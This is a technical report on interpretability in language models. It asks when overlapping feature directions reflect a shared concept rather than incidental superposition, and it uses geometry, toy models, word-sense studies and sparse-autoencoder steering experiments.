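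Even if the researcher rules out both explanations and establishes that the French and baseball directions overlap, the shared part may not correspond to any property of the text. The directions may overlap only because the layer has too few dimensions to keep all its features orthogonal.

A loss of 25 per cent would be far too large for random placement to explain in a layer of realistic width. But it wouldn't show that the features share a concept, because training can also place features close together for other reasons, such as frequent co-occurrence.

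### Two pairs at the same angle

Take three feature directions a, b and c, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Let c stand for "French city", a for whatever is specific to Paris, and b for whatever is specific to Lyon. The two cities then have the directions

Paris = (a + c)/√2

Lyon = (b + c)/√2

Every term in the dot product of these directions vanishes except c·c, which leaves an overlap of 1/2. Suppose that French and baseball have no common component, but the network has given them the same overlap. Projecting out French then removes 25 per cent of baseball, just as projecting out Paris removes 25 per cent of Lyon. In the toy network's triangles, unrelated features have an overlap of −0.5, so projecting out one of them also removes 25 per cent of each of the others.

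We cannot distinguish these cases by the two directions alone, because a rotation of the activation space can carry any pair at 60 degrees onto any other. The cities differ in having a third feature, c, whose removal takes 50 per cent from each of them.

Finding a direction with that effect isn't enough, because removing other directions also takes exactly half of French and half of baseball. A layer with more than three dimensions has infinitely many such directions. The readout along any of them is 0.71 whenever French or baseball is active at strength 1, so the direction may even look like a feature that is active with both. Removing the direction midway between the two features does even more damage.

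| Direction projected out | Loss to Paris | Loss to Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 100% | 25% |
| a (specific to Paris) | 50% | 0 |
| c (French city) | 50% | 50% |
| Midway between Paris and Lyon | 75% | 75% |

*Share of its own signal that each feature loses. French and baseball would lose the same amounts to directions at the same angles.*

c is a feature in its own right, unlike the midway direction, because Marseille and Nice activate it and later layers use it. If those cities are built the same way, projecting out Paris removes 25 per cent of each of them and 50 per cent of c. Projecting out French removes 25 per cent of baseball but none of tennis, unless tennis also overlaps with French.

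Trained models contain something close to the Paris and Lyon arrangement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the vectors for general concepts, such as "mammal", with those for more specific ones, such as "dog". On average, the specific concept overlaps with the general one by about 0.72. The part left after subtracting "mammal" from "dog" is roughly at right angles to "mammal", and the corresponding parts of two sibling concepts overlap by about −0.30.

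A pair of siblings with exactly these average values would overlap by about 0.37. Projecting out one sibling would remove 14 per cent of the other, while projecting out the general concept would remove 52 per cent of each.

This geometry doesn't show that later layers use the general part for both. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same near-right angle between the general concept and the specific remainder in synthetic embeddings computed from how often words occur together. These embeddings have no later layers. The paper concludes that the pattern in a language model need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

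### Related features at right angles

Features can also be related in meaning without overlapping. Suppose the two cities differ only in the sign of their component along a direction s, so that Paris is (c + s)/√2 and Lyon is (c − s)/√2. Their dot product is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so projecting out Paris leaves Lyon unchanged. Removing c still halves both, and by the definition they share a concept.

If c and s lie along two neurons, these directions are the rotated pair from Shi and colleagues, and zeroing the first neuron halves both features. A researcher who inferred a shared concept from this would be right if the features were Paris and Lyon and the neuron represented "French city", but wrong if they were French and baseball and the neuron represented nothing of its own.

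Related features can also share no dimensions. In one code that Olah discusses, every combination of colour and shape has its own neuron, so the directions for red circles and red squares are at right angles. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum fitted to predict a property from the activations, could still detect red by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes, but Olah thinks that such a network should not count as having a feature for red. Removing the red-circle neuron would leave red squares intact, although people would call the two related.

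### Three hard cases

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, these have no underlying feature in common, so they share a dimension but not a concept. A common part, such as two round shapes side by side that could be eyes or headlights, would count as a shared concept only if the network represented it as a feature and later layers used it for both cats and cars. It also wouldn't explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

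*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a more extreme hypothetical case, a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If each feature uses only its own neuron, with the same sign, the two features on a neuron overlap completely. Zeroing the neuron then destroys both, even though their meanings are unrelated.

However, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts sharing a neuron tend to activate it in largely separate ranges. If cats usually produced an activation near 2 and cars one near 5, zeroing the neuron would damage both concepts, but changing only activations near 2 might spare cars.

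Hot and cold are opposite ends of one scale, and a network could represent them by directions s and −s. Their overlap is then −1, as in an antipodal pair of unrelated features, and projecting out either one destroys both. No third feature is part of both, so by the definition they don't share a concept. They are better described as a single feature, temperature, which takes positive and negative values. A network could also add a component t for "about temperature", so that hot is t + s and cold is t − s. Hot and cold would then share a concept, and they would be at right angles to each other if t and s were at right angles and had the same length.

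Research on such scales often measures only s. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, constructed 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, by subtracting the vectors of opposite words and averaging the differences over ten pairs for each scale. Subtraction cancels whatever the opposites share. The method can still show whether different scales overlap. In the word embeddings of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, many pairs of scales overlapped by 0.1 to 0.3.

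These overlaps seem to hold information about meaning. Across pairs of scales, they correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings of words on the same scales in a survey of 1,750 respondents. *Whitening*, a transformation that removes correlations between directions, reduced the match between the model's scales and the human ratings by about 20 per cent, as one would expect if the overlaps were informative.

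Kozlowski and colleagues also shifted words along one scale and measured how the model then rated them on the others. The side effects grew in proportion to the overlap between the scales' directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) reports the same result in the middle layers of two Llama models. But incidental overlap would also cause such side effects, because adding α times one direction changes the readout along another by α times their overlap.

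The match with human ratings is better evidence of shared meaning. A plausible third feature is a general good–bad component, which is the largest component in both the survey and the models. Establishing that kind–cruel and soft–hard share a concept would require showing that later layers use this component for both scales.

Suppose a model can recall that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that she won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. If later layers use a feature for Curie to retrieve both facts, the facts share a concept, the person, even though birthplaces and prizes need not be related. Removing the Curie feature would lose both facts, which is a problem for a developer who wants to delete only the birthplace.

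The answer can also depend on the layer. An early layer may hold the feature for Curie, while a later one holds "Warsaw" and "chemistry" along orthogonal directions. Ablating the Curie feature in the early layer would then damage both facts, but projecting out "Warsaw" in the later layer would not affect "chemistry".

### Who decides what is unrelated

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether its features are judged to be related. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, whose features must be unrelated, from *multifaceted* ones, which respond to many types of feature. People can easily judge that cats and cars are unrelated, but a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains far too many pairs to judge by hand.

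Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, automated the judgement for dictionaries of that size in two small language models. One language model wrote a short description of what each latent responds to. A second model turned each description into a *text embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning. They measured relatedness by the cosine between two such vectors. Unlike overlap, which compares directions inside the network under study, this cosine compares descriptions.

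The researchers then grouped latents with similar descriptions and treated latents from different groups as distinct in meaning. They needed the groups because a dictionary can split one neuron into latents with related meanings, such as several breeds of dog, and another into latents with distinct meanings, such as cats and cars. The cut-off for similarity is partly a matter of choice, so they repeated the analysis at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Two descriptions with a similarity of 0.35 would usually count as distinct at a cut-off of 0.40 and as related at 0.15.

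For one layer, they also had a different model write the descriptions, and the main results held. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one model's wording. But both models' descriptions could omit a property that the features share, particularly if it has no short name in English.

For images, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. Its polysemanticity index is high when the images that most activate a neuron form clear clusters, the clusters match labelled categories, and CLIP embeds the clusters far apart. As with text embeddings, this method relies on another network to measure how related the concepts are.

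Another approach is to judge a unit by how the network uses it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers test for a single meaning in several ways, such as checking whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs or has a short description, and that a unit can pass one test and fail another. The paper argues that only two criteria define a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, the neuron for cats and cars would have one meaning if later layers used its activation as one variable, even if people saw the pictures as unrelated.

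Some writers go further and argue that many mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs are concepts people don't use. The online essay *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* suggests that many neurons that respond to such mixtures represent abstract but unified ideas, and that a model might build a specific word like "klezmer" from parts such as traditional music, Jewish culture and the clarinet. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. By that definition, a latent that fires on tigers and cars is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, which has no word for that set.

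Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. The latent's tokens matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The latent for b, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers say these latents had learned roughly "the letter near the start". A person looking for a common topic might call those tokens unrelated. However, the researchers could not identify a meaning for some combinations of latents that often fired together.

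People can also easily find patterns where there are none. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, looked at the inputs that most strongly activate random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for trained neurons. A plausible name for what French and baseball have in common is therefore weak evidence that the network represents it. The definition of a shared concept requires later layers to use the third feature for both French and baseball, whether or not that feature has a name.

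## Why overlap between features is not random

Training can give French and baseball an overlap of 0.5, which random placement would almost never do. Where a network places a feature depends partly on which other features occur in the same inputs, so two features can overlap heavily even if they have no part in common.

### Features that occur together and features that never do

In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, suppose each feature is present (with value 1) with probability p, and both are present with probability q. If the features have opposite directions, they cancel whenever both are present, so the expected loss is 2q. If they have the same direction, each with a weight of 0.71, both readouts are correct when both features are present. When only one is present, both readouts are 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. This happens with probability 2(p − q), so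 the expected loss is p − q.

If we ignore the bias, opposite directions therefore give a lower loss than a common direction when q is below p/3, that is, when fewer than a third of the inputs that contain one feature also contain the other. Two features can share the dimension without error by pointing in opposite directions if they never occur together, or in the same direction if they always do.

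The comparison depends on how often the features occur together, which isn't the same as correlation. Two independent features that are each present 40 per cent of the time are uncorrelated, but they occur together 16 per cent of the time, which is more than a third of the time each is present. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly argues that a sparse autoencoder's latents can mix several features because those features often occur together, not because they are correlated as such.

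Elhage and colleagues tested more features, grouped into sets. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all inactive, much as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in photographs of animals. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

When a network was trained to represent two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, it placed the members of each pair at right angles, whereas it placed the members of anti-correlated pairs in opposite directions. Three correlated pairs can't all have right angles in a plane, and the network arranged them as a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side.

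When the researchers made the features in the hexagon more frequent, the features merged in pairs. They all stayed separate when active up to about 5 per cent of the time, and all three pairs had merged by about 25 per cent. A merged pair has a single direction, so the network can no longer distinguish the two features.

| How the two features occur | Arrangement | Overlap | Loss to one when the other is projected out |
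|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with enough room | Right angles | 0 | 0 |
| Together, with less room | Side by side in a hexagon | 0.5 | 25% |
| Together, with too little room | Merged | 1 | 100% |
| Never together | Opposite | −1 | 100% |

*Arrangements from the toy experiments, with losses calculated from the angles and a regular hexagon assumed.*

Projecting out a feature's direction can therefore do the most damage to features that never occur with it. Even in the hexagon, the removed feature's correlated partner loses only 25 per cent of its signal, while the feature on the opposite side, which belongs to another pair, loses all of it. Subtracting a latent would avoid this, because the latent doesn't fire when only the opposite feature is active.

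A larger model has the same weakness. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, so each set fills all ten dimensions and almost all the overlap is between the sets. The Pythagorean argument used earlier implies that projecting out one feature removes a total of one feature's worth of signal from the other set and almost nothing from the other features in its own. If the sets were parts of animals and parts of buildings, removing "fur" would damage windows and doors but barely affect ears and eyes. A researcher who checked only pictures of animals would miss most of the side effects.

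How often a feature occurs also affects how much it overlaps with others. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the others moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

The toy network would put two features that rarely occur together in opposite directions, whether or not their meanings are related. It would do this with French and German, which are related languages but rarely appear in the same sentence, and with Python code and romance novels, which are unrelated and rarely appear in the same text. Separately trained networks may therefore group the same unrelated features, so a grouping that recurs across networks doesn't necessarily represent a concept.

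### Why exclusive features are cheap to overlap

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains these arrangements by dividing interference into two kinds. *Alternating interference* occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, and the network must avoid detecting the absent one. *Simultaneous interference* occurs when both are present, and the network must avoid overestimating the strength of either.

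With the earlier overlap of 0.31, the baseball readout is 0.31 for French alone, 1 for baseball alone and 1.31 for both. A threshold between 0.31 and 1 removes the alternating kind of interference. To remove the simultaneous kind as well, the network would have to give the same output for 1 and 1.31 but zero for 0.31. A ReLU with a bias can't do that, because its output keeps rising once the input passes the threshold.

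If two features are independent and each occurs with probability p, simultaneous interference has probability p². Alternating interference has probability 2p(1 − p), which is roughly proportional to p when p is small. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. As features become rarer, the harm from simultaneous interference therefore falls faster than the benefit, while the harm from alternating interference falls at about the same rate as the benefit. The paper concludes that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share dimensions.

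Features that exclude each other cannot interfere by being active at the same time. The paper's main example is the *n-gram*, a fixed sequence of tokens such as "social security" or "prime factors". The number of possible n-grams is enormous, but only one of a given length can end at any one token. In the early layers of the Pythia models, the researchers found many neurons that each respond to a wide range of unrelated n-grams. Three such neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. Zeroing one of these neurons should therefore weaken the detection of many unrelated phrases.

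Features such as "this text is in French" can occur with almost any topic, and they seem to have their own neurons. When the researchers ablated a neuron for French, the model's predictions for other kinds of text hardly changed. They caution that it is hard to prove such a neuron has only one meaning, since it might also respond to something very rare.

French and baseball fall between these cases. Few French texts are about baseball, so if the two features overlapped, they would rarely interfere by being active at the same time. Training would put little pressure on the network to separate them.

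### When interference helps

The toy models of 2022 mostly treat interference as an error, but it can also help when features are correlated. To explain how, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* splits the readout of feature i, before the ReLU, into three parts:

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

Here fᵢ is the true value of the feature, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first part is the signal, the second is the interference, and the third is the bias. In the merged pair with weights of 0.71, the signal and the interference are both 0.5 when both features are present, so half of each correct readout comes from the other feature.

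The same thing can happen with many features if their values follow a small number of patterns. For example, the season might largely determine which months a text mentions. If the data contain no more independent patterns than the layer has dimensions, the best linear network reconstructs every feature exactly. Since the total is then correct, and the bias is zero once the averages have been subtracted, the interference must equal

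(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

which is precisely what the signal lacks. A feature with a squared length of 0.1 gets 90 per cent of its readout from other features. Real text only approximately meets this condition. The variation that doesn't fit the patterns still causes false readings, so the network also needs the ReLU and a negative bias.

*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours the linear solution, in which correlated features reconstruct one another. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In the linear solution, they add up to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, so the linear solution can greatly reduce the penalty in a narrow layer.

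The researchers tested this by training the 2022 network on Wikipedia text. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Its value was 1 if the word appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The true features are known, as in the toy models, but their correlations come from real writing.

With 200 dimensions, words clustered by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay. The directions for the months formed a circle, which matches the data, where January appears with February and December more often than with August. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with, so a mention of December raised its readout. If a text mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to the "Christmas" readout almost cancelled.

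When "Christmas" was the only active word, the network reconstructed it with a value of just 0.2. Interference from words such as "December" and "Day" improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test samples that contained "Christmas". The network relied on context even more for "Beatles", which it could hardly reconstruct alone. In real samples, related words helped it explain more than half of the variance of "Beatles".

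In the 2022 picture, subtracting exactly French's contribution to the activations removes only an error, so the baseball readout stays correct. But if the network uses "December" to reconstruct "Christmas", subtracting exactly December's contribution removes useful information and makes the "Christmas" readout worse. The joint damage reflects an association in the text, so the overlap isn't incidental. It doesn't establish a shared concept, though, since no later layer in this network uses a third feature, such as "winter", for both words.

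The older account still describes most words that the network recovers. By the researchers' threshold, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in a network with 800 dimensions, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Correlated features also separate when the network has enough dimensions, as in the 2022 experiments. In a small synthetic version with twelve months, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve.

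Topic clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words in its input so far. These models were all trained to reconstruct or recall words, and other factors may affect how features are arranged in a model trained to predict the next token.

Even words that the network reconstructed poorly landed among related words, so a sensible-looking cluster doesn't show that the network represents its members well. The researchers suggest that a network can place a rare word in the right region by using directions the word shares with correlated words, before the network has the capacity to represent the word itself.

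Similar shapes can also arise without any correlation in the data. In another experiment, a network learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the city vectors still formed a map because the network represented coordinates. Removing the coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent, while removing everything else reduced it only to 93 per cent. The network uses the part that the city vectors have in common, so their overlap is much closer to a shared concept than the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is.

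### One word with two meanings

A neuron may respond to "bank" in sentences about both lending and rivers. It could be storing two unrelated features for lack of room, or it could be responding to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested the second explanation in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*

One study used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. For each word, it compared neuron activations in four kinds of sentence pair, in which the word was the same or different and the meaning was the same or different. It measured the cosine between two patterns of activation, not the overlap between two feature directions.

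In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in two different senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. This gap can be expressed as a fraction of the full range of similarity, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. In GPT-2, the fraction fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form still had an influence in the last layer, but a weaker one.

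The two uses of "bank" share a word form, which a model presumably needs to work out which meaning applies. If later layers use the word form for both meanings, it meets this report's definition of a shared concept, even though it is only a string of letters. Damage to the model's handling of both lending and rivers would then be evidence that they share a real component, though not a meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa then ablated neurons in GPT-2. They called a neuron *sense-selective* if its average activations for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and *sense-blind* if they differed by less than half of one. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons per group with average values and measured the change in *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

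| Effect of ablating neurons that are | Selective for first sense | Selective for second sense | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for first sense | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for second sense | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Gap between the two | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

*Change in GPT-2's perplexity after ablation, as Ait Hou and Hwa report it. Gaps may differ slightly because of rounding.*

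The average gap for the two sense-selective groups is 1.59, 6.6 times the gap for sense-blind neurons. Most of this difference comes from the second sense. For the first sense, the gap is less than three times the sense-blind gap, and ablating random neurons changed the model's perplexity more (0.64) than ablating the selective ones (0.55). The table supports the claim that some neurons separate the senses, but the 6.6 figure makes the effect look more uniform than it is.

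Ablating sense-blind neurons hardly changed the average perplexity for either sense, but individual words could behave differently. For "match", ablating these neurons in one layer damaged both senses about equally.

Word form also affects sparse autoencoders. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active on these words did not distinguish their senses, and the figures were similar in GPT-2 with a dictionary four times as large. But a latent can fail to separate two senses without responding to word form. One of the researchers' examples fires for 232 words, including "church" and "kick", and on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A latent active that often can hardly identify a word, though the researchers interpret this one as encoding word form.

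Better evidence comes from neurons that the researchers selected for responding consistently to one word and much less to others. They did not use sense labels to select them. In GPT-2, 67 per cent of these neurons were sense-blind, and only 0.1 per cent were sense-selective.

It is less clear how much supposed superposition this explains. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for word form, they reclassified 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, averaged over layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound, but the correction still leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

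### Chance at the start of training

Features can also end up on the same neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance begin on the same neuron. They show, with theory and experiments, that training can then strengthen this overlap. They identify several possible causes, including noise in the neurons and regularisation (penalties added to the training loss).

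Having more neurons than features doesn't prevent collisions, in which two features start out strongest on the same neuron. Suppose 100 features each start out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of colliding, so about five pairs should collide. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of collisions. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that, mathematically, a constant fraction of the initial collisions can always produce polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

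The survey also cites a different view, from Scherlis and colleagues, that features share dimensions only when giving them more capacity would not reduce the loss. The two accounts are compatible in the toy setting that Lecomte and colleagues studied, where no input contains two features at once. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs, a ReLU on each readout can remove the interference between them, so moving one to an unused neuron would not reduce the loss.

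If the two features sharing a neuron occurred together, they would partly cancel, and separating them would reduce the training loss. Incidental polysemanticity may therefore be less common among features that often occur in the same text. In the toy setting, zeroing the shared neuron would destroy both features, even if hundreds of other neurons were unused.

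## What sparse dictionaries show about unrelated features that overlap

Researchers don't have a list of a real language model's features, so they often use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as candidates. They can search this dictionary of latents for unrelated pairs, such as French and baseball, measure how much the two overlap, and check whether changing one affects how the model handles the other. How much this reveals about the model depends on how the dictionary was made.

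### How a sparse autoencoder learns its latents

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into one activation for each latent:

a = Act(E h + e)

E is a matrix with one row per latent, e is a list of constants, and Act is a function that sets most of the results to zero. It can be a ReLU, or it can be TopK, which keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its activation, plus another constant:

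ĥ = Σ aᵢ wᵢ + b

Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two parts, which Gong and colleagues give in this form:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the network to reconstruct each input from few latents. This penalty includes the length of each direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without using fewer latents. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity.

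This loss doesn't directly penalize overlap, and the encoder can correct for it. If two directions of length 1, w₁ and w₂, overlap by c, the encoder can read the first with the vector (w₁ − c w₂)/(1 − c²), which gives 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Two latents can therefore point in similar directions and still fire on different inputs. But the language model's later layers may not make the same correction, so changing the activations along one latent's direction can still affect the other feature.

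### Three ways to compare two latents

The first comparison measures how much two decoder columns overlap in direction. Gong and colleagues report that in one layer of Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two language models, 14.5 per cent of pairs overlap by 0.1 or more. If the directions were random, only about 1.2 per cent of pairs would overlap that much in the layer's 512 dimensions, so random placement can't explain most of these overlaps. Larger overlaps are less common. When the researchers grouped latents at an overlap of 0.4, the vast majority of groups contained a single latent.

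A second way to compare features is by meaning, which Gong and colleagues measure as the similarity between embedded descriptions, using the four cut-offs described earlier. In the same layer, 89.6 per cent of pairs fall below the loosest cut-off, 0.4, and so count as unrelated, while 14.0 per cent fall below the strictest, 0.15.

Latents can also be compared by *co-activation*, the correlation between their activations over a collection of texts. This is hard to measure because most latents are inactive on most texts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, calculated it from 99 prompts, but they advise caution about the averages because so many latents never fired on any of the prompts.

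The three measures can disagree, as they would for French and German, which are related in meaning but rarely occur together. When two features overlap but have dissimilar descriptions, co-activation could show whether an association in the text might explain the overlap. Gong and colleagues chose their pairs by direction and meaning, which doesn't rule out that explanation.

### Steering with unrelated latents

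Gong and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small because Neuronpedia, a public library of sparse autoencoders, had dictionaries for all the main parts of every layer in both. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents. They picked 180 target latents in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2 small. For each target, they chose about 15 latents from groups with a different meaning, spread over five bands of overlap: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 1.

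They then used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α wᵢ

Adding a feature's direction at strength α changes other readouts by α times the overlap, so adding the French direction at strength 10 should move the baseball readout by 0.5 if the overlap is 0.05, and by 4.5 if it is 0.45.

The researchers measured the effect on the model's output. For each target, they had another language model write three unfinished sentences that lead naturally to the token that activates the target most. They defined the target tokens as those that activate the target at 80 per cent or more of its maximum, and scored how close the model's predictions came to them. Each token in the vocabulary contributes to this score in proportion to its predicted probability and to the similarity between its embedding and that of the nearest target token.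 A second score is the total probability of the target tokens.

Steering with a latent whose meaning was unrelated moved the predictions towards the target, and latents with more overlap tended to have stronger effects. This pattern held at all four cut-offs for relatedness. It also held in regressions that controlled for the type of layer and the similarity of the two descriptions, including one version that also controlled for the score before steering. So if two pairs have equally dissimilar descriptions, the pair with more overlap should have the larger effect.

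For each sentence, the researchers tried strengths between −20 and 20 and kept the result that moved the output furthest towards the target without badly disrupting the model. This inflates the absolute size of the effects. The comparison between bands is more informative, because they selected results the same way in each band.

On the first score, the effects were also about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia. The researchers suspected that many of the target latents in GPT-2 small had little control over the output. When they kept only targets whose own direction moved the output, the effects grew about fivefold in Pythia and a hundredfold in GPT-2 small, and the gap shrank to a factor of about ten. A smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, which is deeper than GPT-2 small, gave a result between the two, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. On the second score, the three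 models had similar effects in the highest bands.

Individual examples suggest that latents with dissimilar descriptions can still have related meanings. In one example, the target was a latent for places, and steering Pythia with a latent for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" and "London" after "In the next week, we will go to". Many place names, including these two, are also surnames, so the two latents may overlap because their meanings are related.

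In another example, the target was a latent for expressions of sadness in GPT-2 small, and the steering latent was for positive or negative outcomes. In a sentence about a woman hearing bad news, steering brought "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" into the ten most likely words and pushed out "bad" and "guilty". The new words describe feelings, but hardly sadness. A score based on embedding similarity can count a shift towards the target's general subject as a shift towards the target itself.

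The researchers also steered with gradients from outside the dictionary. They calculated each gradient at the token that most activates an overlapping latent, where it indicates how small changes at that token affect the layer. Steering with these gradients had about ten times the effect of steering with latents' directions, but the effect hardly depended on overlap. Gradients taken from the target latent itself should have worked best if overlap caused the effect, yet they worked less well than those from unrelated latents. The gradient results are therefore weaker evidence about overlap than the results from latents' directions, even though the effects are larger.

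Interventions based on overlaps found in the two small models also shifted the predictions of larger models, though not for every kind of target.

Khan and colleagues examined whether overlap makes a latent easier to steer. They selected latents linked to the refusal of harmful requests and looked for the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose 50 nearest neighbours lay closer in direction tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength was −0.29 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. It was weaker in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and it disappeared at the deepest layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B.

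Their explanation is that steering one latent also moves its neighbours, some of which also promote refusal. They found little reliable evidence that co-activation helped predict the steering strength required, but their 99 prompts were a weak test. Moving the neighbours lets weaker steering work, but it could also make steering less precise. They left side effects on other behaviour to later work, so their experiment can't show how much precision is lost.

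### From added influence to lost ability

Gong and colleagues mostly steered by adding a direction and looked for an increase in the target, not for the loss of a second ability. Applying their results to ablation requires some caution, because addition and removal scale differently with overlap. At an overlap of 0.4, the second feature receives 40 per cent of the added strength, but projecting out the first direction removes only 16 per cent of the second feature's signal. At an overlap of 0.1, the figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

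Steering can also be stronger than ablation. A researcher can add a direction at 20 times its unit length, but an ablation can remove only the amount already present. Steering also affects texts where the first feature is absent, on which subtracting its latent would change nothing. Subtracting one of two latents might therefore cause no measurable damage to the other, even if the pair influence each other under strong steering.

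The researchers linked a neuron to a group of related latents when their connection was stronger than 0.2, then counted the groups linked to each neuron. More than a third of the neurons with strong connections were linked to only one or two groups. A few, which the researchers call super-neurons, were linked to more than 500. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor from 0 to 20. Factors below 1 weaken the neuron, and 0 masks it completely.

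Neurons with more groups generally influenced the output more, but masking the super-neurons had less effect than masking less crowded neurons. Amplifying the super-neurons often had a far greater effect than amplifying other neurons.

Amplifying a neuron has a larger effect than masking it partly because it changes the activation more. If the activation is 1, masking changes it by 1, while multiplying it by 20 changes it by 19. That applies to every neuron, however, so it doesn't explain why masking a super-neuron does so little. The neuron's connections to its features may be too weak to matter. If a connection of 0.2 is the neuron's weight in a direction of length 1, zeroing the neuron removes only 0.2², or 4 per cent, of that feature's signal. Hundreds of such losses might barely change any prediction, and later layers may compensate for some of them. One would expect joint degradation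 to be most obvious after masking a neuron that serves hundreds of unrelated features, so the small effect counts against using the number of features on a neuron to predict how much damage its removal would do.

### Are the overlapping pairs really unrelated?

Some overlapping pairs appeared in both small models. The researchers selected pairs whose overlap was above 0.4 and whose descriptions had a similarity below 0.2, and required the matching pairs in the two models to have similar descriptions. This gave 459,229 pairs. They then asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, whether each pair had any plausible association, including loose ones such as "boat" and "sand".

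At least one of the two judges found an association in 27.7 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek-V3 found one in 9.5 per cent and GPT-5-mini in 26.8 per cent, so both found one in only 8.6 per cent. They gave the same answer for 80.9 per cent of pairs, but mostly because both usually answered "unrelated". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.41 for the pairs from Pythia and 0.22 for those from GPT-2 small.

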